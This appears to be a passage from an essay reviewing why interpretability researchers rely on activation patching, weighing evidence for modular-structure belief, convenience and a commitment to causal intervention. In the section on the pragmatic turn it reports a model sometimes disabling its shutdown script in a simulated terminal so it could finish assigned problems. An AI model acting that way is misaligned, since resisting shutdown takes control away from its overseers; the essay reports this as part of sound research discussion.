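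*Mech interp lacks good paradigms* is less favourable in judging whether the field's main ideas are well supported, general and useful for further work. It rates the mathematical framework for transformers by Elhage and colleagues very highly, but considers it too low-level, like a description of an animal's chemistry when the question is whether the animal has goals. It finds the evidence for superposition incomplete, and is harsher on the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions, which it says mostly explains results after the fact. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues had similarly found that most studies in the field shared no theoretical foundation.

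Some of this disagreement is about what "pre-paradigmatic" means. Adam Shai, commenting on Sharkey's post, suspected that people who use the word mean only that the field has no good paradigm yet. Sharkey replied that the question may not matter much for what researchers do. Sharkey had already conceded in the post that the field could look pre-paradigmatic as a branch of machine learning.

Kuhn's 1969 distinction between frameworks and exemplars removes more of the conflict. Both posts define a paradigm broadly, as a framework of concepts or a whole set of theories, methods and standards. A field can lack an agreed framework and still have exemplars that its members imitate. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* does not include patching among the candidates it rates, presumably because patching is a technique and not a theory, but studies built on patching are among the field's most imitated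 work.

Kuhn expected arguments about methods both before a paradigm forms and when an established one is in trouble. The amount of such argument therefore can't show whether the field is in a crisis, as Sharkey holds, or never had secure foundations. Sharkey's history suggests looking at the unit of analysis instead. The preferred unit moved from neurons to sparse features, and may move again to parts of the weights, while intervention remained a shared method.

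### Three explanations and what they predict

These cases suggest three explanations for the spread of patching. Its users may share a belief that networks consist of localized, separable parts. They may find it convenient. Or they may agree on something weaker, that nobody should make a claim about a network's internals without intervening on them, and leave open how those internals are organized. Each explanation predicts something different:

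| | Shared belief in separable parts | Convenience | Agreement on intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Researchers converge on the same ones | They use whatever the software offers | They vary the unit and test the choice |
| Assumptions | They state or defend modularity | They rarely discuss it | They discuss what an intervention can show |
| Contrary results | They revise the picture, or defend it | They carry on as before | They change units or controls and keep intervening |
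| Reasons for patching | It suits how networks are built | It is quick, and others' results are comparable | Correlations are not enough |

If researchers with incompatible views of the network kept using patching, that would count against shared belief as the explanation. But it would not show whether they patch for convenience or because they think claims need intervention, since both explanations predict it. Their response to a method that needs less compute and gives similar-looking results can separate the two. Researchers who patch for convenience should switch to that method, while those who think claims need intervention should use it to shortlist candidates and still patch them.

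Some of the predictions provide weaker evidence than they seem to. Given Kuhn's point about silence, leaving assumptions unstated is only slight evidence against shared belief. Stated reasons are also imperfect evidence, because a paper gives the reasons its authors expect reviewers to accept. Few researchers would write that they chose a method because the library was already installed, and Fujimura heard about grants and jobs in interviews.

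How researchers respond to a contrary result is a more reliable sign that they believe a theory than the tools they use. Lorentz showed that he had believed his hypothesis about the electron by giving it up when he thought an experiment had refuted it. Researchers who use patching would show the same if they withdrew or narrowed their claims about components after learning that backup components, interactions between components or the choice of corrupted prompt could explain their patching scores.

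These explanations can also apply to different people, or to the same person at different times. A student may start patching because a course teaches it, come to think in terms of components, and later keep only the belief that claims should be backed by interventions. A count of users would not distinguish these three stages.

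## Why researchers use patching

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same but Different*, used path patching to study whether language models handle English and Chinese with the same circuits. They wrote that the method's advantage is "primarily its wide adoption". Using a familiar method made their results easier to trust and let them check that they could reproduce earlier findings.

They started with the indirect object task, which they also translated into Chinese. In BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, both versions relied mostly on the same heads, and these heads had the roles that Wang and colleagues had described in GPT-2 small. If researchers trust an experiment because it reproduces a known circuit, agreement between studies is less independent than it looks. But not every result here matched the known circuit. A model trained only on Chinese had no negative name movers, and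 had a different kind of head that suppressed the repeated name.

Path patching also needs a matched pair of prompts, which Zhang and colleagues could not build in Chinese for their second task, the past tense. Chinese verbs do not change form as English verbs do ("walk", "walked"), so no change to the prompt could switch the right answer from one form to the other. They therefore added a second method, information flow routes, which estimates how much each head contributes to the residual stream and needs no pair. This method tends to return larger and more generic circuits, and because it was new, nobody knew what results to expect from it. Its results mostly agreed with those from path patching.

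These researchers kept both path patching and the method that needs no prompt design, although they could have dropped path patching if they cared only about convenience. Still, their explanation for using it was wide adoption, which fits the convenience hypothesis best because it is a reason to use a method regardless of what the method assumes about networks.

Some people also say they choose methods for explaining models because they are convenient. For the position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods. Respondents could give several reasons for their choice, and 18 cited ease of implementation or documentation, 16 cited popularity, and only 10 cited rigorous research behind the method. But 24 of the 34 had used feature attribution,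 which scores parts of the input, so the survey is weak evidence about patching in particular.

Other writers value patching because it tests causal claims. Lincroft and colleagues introduce it to beginners by contrasting it with a technique that only reads a model's internal states. Zhao calls it the basic tool for turning a circuit hypothesis into a causal test, but adds that one successful patch is not strong evidence unless the researcher also shows that removing the circuit destroys the behaviour, that a simpler replacement preserves it, and that the effect carries over to new examples.

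*Causal Abstraction* argues that claims about neural networks can face unusually strict tests because researchers can measure and change every value inside a network exactly, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy. In most sciences a decisive intervention is expensive or impossible, but in a neural network it takes a few lines of code. That makes it hard to tell whether researchers use interventions on principle or because they are easy.

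### Appeals to sparse and modular structure

Some recent papers rely, to varying degrees, on the idea that networks have separable parts. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) is among those that rely on it most. It argues that understanding a network's algorithms requires breaking its weights down into interpretable primitives, and it represents the result as a sparse graph of features and their dependencies.

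The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) is more cautious. It cites induction heads and the indirect object circuit as evidence that researchers can break complex behaviours into smaller circuits, "at least in some cases". It describes both as well-scoped phenomena, and says that transformer behaviour emerges from interactions distributed across heads, MLP layers and the residual stream.

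*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) argues that the more a system supports localization, the more mechanistically interpretable it is, and recommends designing networks with localization as a constraint. Someone who thought ordinary networks were already well localized would have little reason to recommend this.

Other researchers use patching to test whether an effect is localized. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task when added to its activations. Under the heading "Causal Localization", it reports patching each layer and measuring how much accuracy returned. The average recovery was 0.275 to 0.295 in Llama models and 0.101 in an instruction-tuned Gemma model. The paper interprets this as evidence that Llama concentrates the effect in a few layers and Gemma spreads it out, though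 low recovery from single-layer patches could have other causes.

### Stated assumptions

Two recent overviews differ on whether they list locality as a core assumption of the field. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists the idea that features and circuits can be localized to particular components as one of the field's core and often implicit assumptions, and cites the papers on causal tracing, the indirect object circuit and ACDC as examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, has a chapter on four core hypotheses of the field: linear representation, superposition, models' privileged access to their own workings, and the similarity of what different models learn. The chapter's list doesn't include locality or modularity, although the survey covers knowledge localization elsewhere.

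The first overview attributes the assumption to other people, and the second may omit it because it seemed too obvious or too doubtful. A more direct approach is to check what researchers write about their own assumptions.

Lin and Liu (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold before a measured effect supports a causal claim. Economists routinely state such conditions, and Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same. They list three for activation patching:

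- The patched components account for all the causal pathways.
- The patch does not activate dormant parallel circuits.
- The metric reflects the property that the researcher cares about.

One coder first rated ten papers from four lines of research, which Lin and Liu had picked deliberately rather than at random. Two coders then independently rated a set of 30. The rules depended heavily on wording. A paper that used "causal interventions" only as the name of a method counted as making an implicit causal claim. The top rating for disclosure required a dedicated section on identification assumptions, and discussion elsewhere counted as partial. The last column gives the coders' raw agreement, followed by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement:

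| Question | Ten papers | Agreement on the 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and give its basis? | 0 with a basis, 2 explicit without one, 8 implicit | 80% (0.56) |
| Does the paper state its identification assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 partly, 4 not at all | 57% (0.26) |
| Does it include a test that could falsify them? | 0 yes, 3 partly, 7 no | 77% (0.52) |
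| Does a validation score, such as faithfulness, stand in for them? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no | 77% (0.43) |

None of the ten papers had a dedicated section, and neither coder recorded one for any of the 30. The second result is weak evidence about main texts, because those coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic metadata. The evidence about main texts therefore comes from ten papers and one coder. Lin and Liu acknowledge that they did not recode full texts, but they still call the absence a robust finding.

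The coders agreed least on disclosure because they differed over whether informal remarks about limitations count. For the last question, taking the more lenient rating wherever the coders disagreed gives 19 of the 30 papers that used validation scores in place of assumptions, and taking the harsher rating gives 26.

Some of the ratings are debatable. For example, the audit records no falsifiability test for Wang and colleagues' paper on the indirect object circuit, but their completeness criterion tests the first of the three assumptions for patching, and they reported that the circuit failed that test. The audit is a better measure of whether a paper presents its assumptions in a recognizable form than of whether the researchers examined them.

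Under the more lenient rule, two of the seven activation patching papers used a validation score in place of the assumptions, compared with all six papers on sparse autoencoders and all three on causal abstraction. The difference favours patching, and Lin and Liu attribute it to published work on patching's failures, such as the study by Makelov and colleagues. Seven abstracts are very few, but the difference is in the direction we would expect if researchers agree on intervention, since people who care what an intervention can show should take criticism of it seriously.

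The audit provides less evidence about shared belief. None of the three assumptions requires a network to be modular, so a paper could state all of them without showing how its writers picture networks. Even if no paper stated any of them, the result would be ambiguous, as Kuhn's account implies.

### Many units and one formal language

The 2026 journal version of the survey by Mueller and colleagues shows little sign that researchers are converging on which parts of a model to patch. It sorts the literature by mediator and finds the same basic intervention applied to whole layers, attention heads, single neurons, groups of neurons, subspaces and learned features. Its abstract still says there is "little unity in the field", as the 2024 version did. If researchers shared a belief in particular separable parts, they should be converging by now.

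Some of this variety is deliberate. In the earlier version, Mueller and colleagues recommend different mediators for different goals. Researchers who only want to know where a behaviour occurs can search layers or heads exhaustively. Those with a definite hypothesis about the algorithm should look for a subspace that matches each of its variables. Those who want to explain a behaviour but have no hypothesis can start with learned features. Mueller and colleagues also expect that better mediators "almost certainly" remain undiscovered.

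Software also explains some of the variety. According to Mueller and colleagues, TransformerLens encourages work on layers, heads and neurons because it supports those interventions directly, and NeuroX does the same for neurons and pyvene for subspaces. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) gives an example of how software can affect patching. In many newer models, several attention heads share one set of keys and values, so the heads are not fully separate units. TransformerLens copies the shared weights for each head, which lets a researcher patch the heads independently but makes the model seem more divisible than it is. The study avoided this problem by patching each head's output, which the heads do not share.

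Researchers' goals also influence the software. Wu, Geiger and others designed pyvene because they wanted to locate subspaces, which ordinary tools did not make easy to patch.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that many researchers do share a more general assumption, that each network has one true decomposition to be found. It cites *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which uses the phrase "carving neural networks at their joints", and Bereska and Gavves, who describe a search for true features. The paper objects that the number of features a sparse autoencoder finds depends on the experimenter's settings, and that researchers have no principled way to choose between the results. If the paper is right about this shared assumption, researchers who disagree about units may still all believe that networks have separable parts.

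*Causal Abstraction*, by Atticus Geiger and others, appeared in a journal in 2025. It describes patching, path patching, causal tracing, ablation, sparse autoencoders and steering in one mathematical language, which seems at first to provide the unity they lacked. Each method compares the network with a simpler causal model and checks whether interventions on one correspond to interventions on the other.

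For mediation analysis, the simpler model is a chain of three variables:

input → mediator → output

If the mediator's indirect effect equals the total effect, the mediator carries all of the input's influence, and the chain needs no separate arrow from input to output. The simpler causal model for ablation has an input, an output and a switch for whether the researcher has disabled the component. Ablation can show that the network uses a component, but this causal model has no variable for what the component represents.

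The same language covers LIME, a method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's responses near one input. LIME doesn't use the network's internals. Because the language can describe both LIME and patching, researchers can use it without accepting any view about how networks are organized inside, much as two economists can write opposing theories as equations.

*Causal Abstraction* defines "modular features", but in a weaker sense than the one at issue. Roughly, a researcher must be able to set one feature without undoing the setting of another. This can be true even if each feature's effect on the output depends on all the others. The paper also compares deep learning models to the weather and the economy, because all three involve many densely connected variables, and says that its approach lets researchers remain "agnostic to the exact units of analysis".

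Researchers who use the framework therefore agree about what a claim means and how to test it. Using it also implies some optimism, since there is no point in looking for a simpler causal model unless one might exist. The field probably hasn't accepted even the common language. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* mentions Geiger's work as a candidate for a formal definition of a mechanistic description, but says the community does not yet share one.

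### After the contrary results

Nobody has counted how often researchers used patching before and after studies challenged the localized picture, so we can't tell whether those results reduced its use. The changes in how researchers use it are easier to see.

Some researchers only added a caveat. In 2024, Mueller and colleagues wrote that localization can be useful for model editing, but noted in a footnote that Hase and colleagues had found it a poor guide to where to edit. Others added controls. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* tests a circuit by patching in activations from a matched prompt, then runs two comparisons. One uses a prompt with the same rule but different random tokens, so any effect that remains cannot depend on the particular tokens. The other patches an equal number of heads chosen at random from outside the circuit. The researchers credit the circuit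 with an effect only if the matched patch outperforms both comparisons.

A third response was to narrow the claim. *Weight Patching* keeps activation patching as its template but uses it only to find where a signal takes effect while the model runs. Even critics of attribution patching, such as Zhang and Wang, still use exact patching as the standard of comparison.

All of these researchers kept intervening and changed something else, as we would expect if they agreed on intervention. But a collection of patching papers would leave out researchers who had abandoned patching, so this evidence overrepresents those who kept using it.

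### The pragmatic turn

A better test came when leading users of patching reconsidered their whole approach. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team would instead work on problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and judge progress by results on concrete tasks. Nanda, Conmy and Kramár, who had all helped develop patching methods, were among the authors.

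They gave several reasons, including that ambitious work had made less progress than they had hoped and that most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length or act as agents. They also listed self-repair as an obstacle, because it means that "we can't get clean info from causal interventions". They had concluded that network components were not separable enough for their original goal, and they changed the goal.

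The post advises researchers to start with the simplest methods that might work, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning. It mentions patching instead as an example of careful experimental design, which the team thinks takes much the same skill as choosing precise edits to a prompt.

In one of their own investigations, the team replaced it with reading the model's reasoning and changing the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems in a simulated terminal, with a warning that it would be shut down before it had finished them all, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the team changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They called this change a causal intervention and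 stopped there because the simple approach had worked.

This complicates the hypothesis that researchers agree on intervention. Google DeepMind's team still measured the effect of a change, but they changed the prompt rather than an internal state. They also wrote that they no longer believe methods that look inside a model are inherently more rigorous. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", which involve no intervention and only detect correlations. A probe that reliably flags dangerous behaviour is useful even if the model never uses the information the probe reads, but showing how the model produces that behaviour would still require an intervention.

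The turn is also consistent with choosing methods for convenience. The team adopted less demanding methods when they served its purpose, and said that the faster a method is to try, the more insight it gives per unit of time. But this doesn't show that the team had earlier chosen patching for convenience, because the team's purpose had since changed.

Critics of the turn defended the ambition to understand networks fully, but not the claim that ordinary networks are easy to break down into understandable parts. Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, described the indirect object circuit, whose heads have 64 channels each, as very complex for such a simple behaviour. Gao's team instead trained new models to have sparse circuits, and could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and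 neurons. To test these circuits, they replaced everything outside them with averages over all the training text, a slightly harder test than using averages over prompts from the task.

Gao guessed that the techniques would extend to existing models, which implies some belief that those models have simple parts to find. One reader replied that self-repair and negative heads had made them less optimistic about this in practice. Google DeepMind responded to entangled components by choosing more modest goals, while Gao's team built less entangled networks. Researchers who firmly believed that ordinary networks consist of separable parts would not have needed to do either.

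*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also criticizes the pragmatic turn, but for a different reason. It objects to judging interpretability tools by whether a chosen metric improves, because researchers may accept a better score in place of understanding. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that both camps are partly right but missing something, and credits the pragmatic camp with grounding its work in actual behaviour. None of these arguments is about patching itself, and researchers in either camp could keep using it.

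*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the pragmatic camp has the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers, but it counts people by research agenda and does not record who uses patching.

### Scoring the three explanations

These are rough judgements of how far each kind of evidence supports each explanation:

| Evidence | Shared belief in separable parts | Convenience | Agreement on intervention |
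|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | Some support | Some support | Good support |
| Stated assumptions | Unclear | Unclear | Slight support |
| Choice of units | Mostly against | Some support | Some support |
| Response to contrary results | Mostly against | Some support | Good support, with exceptions |

Researchers' agreement on using intervention is the best explanation, if it is limited to claims about what causes a behaviour and not extended to every use of a model's internals. It explains why researchers intervene, but not why they so often choose patching or why they patch attention heads. Convenience explains those choices better, because the tools, worked examples and results to compare with already exist. The two explanations are compatible, and most users of patching probably fit both to some degree.

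Some researchers clearly hold a firm belief that networks have separable parts, but that belief is the weakest explanation for why the field as a whole uses patching. A milder belief is harder to rule out. Many researchers seem to expect that a network has some simpler description, and they treat localization as a reasonable first guess about where to find it. Patching would be a natural choice for someone with that expectation, but the reasons researchers publish don't clearly distinguish the expectation from a working heuristic.

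The evidence that researchers use patching because it is convenient is the weakest. It consists of one candid paper, the design of a few software libraries, and a survey in which most respondents were describing another method. Published papers are poor evidence of this motive, so convenience may matter more than they suggest. The evidence about shared belief comes mainly from senior researchers who write survey papers and manifestos, but students who learn patching from a course may think of components more literally than their teachers do.

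A survey of people who use patching could settle much of this. Its questions would need to cover why they chose the method, what they would conclude if noising and denoising gave different results, and whether they would still run exact patches if a method that needed less compute ranked components the same way.
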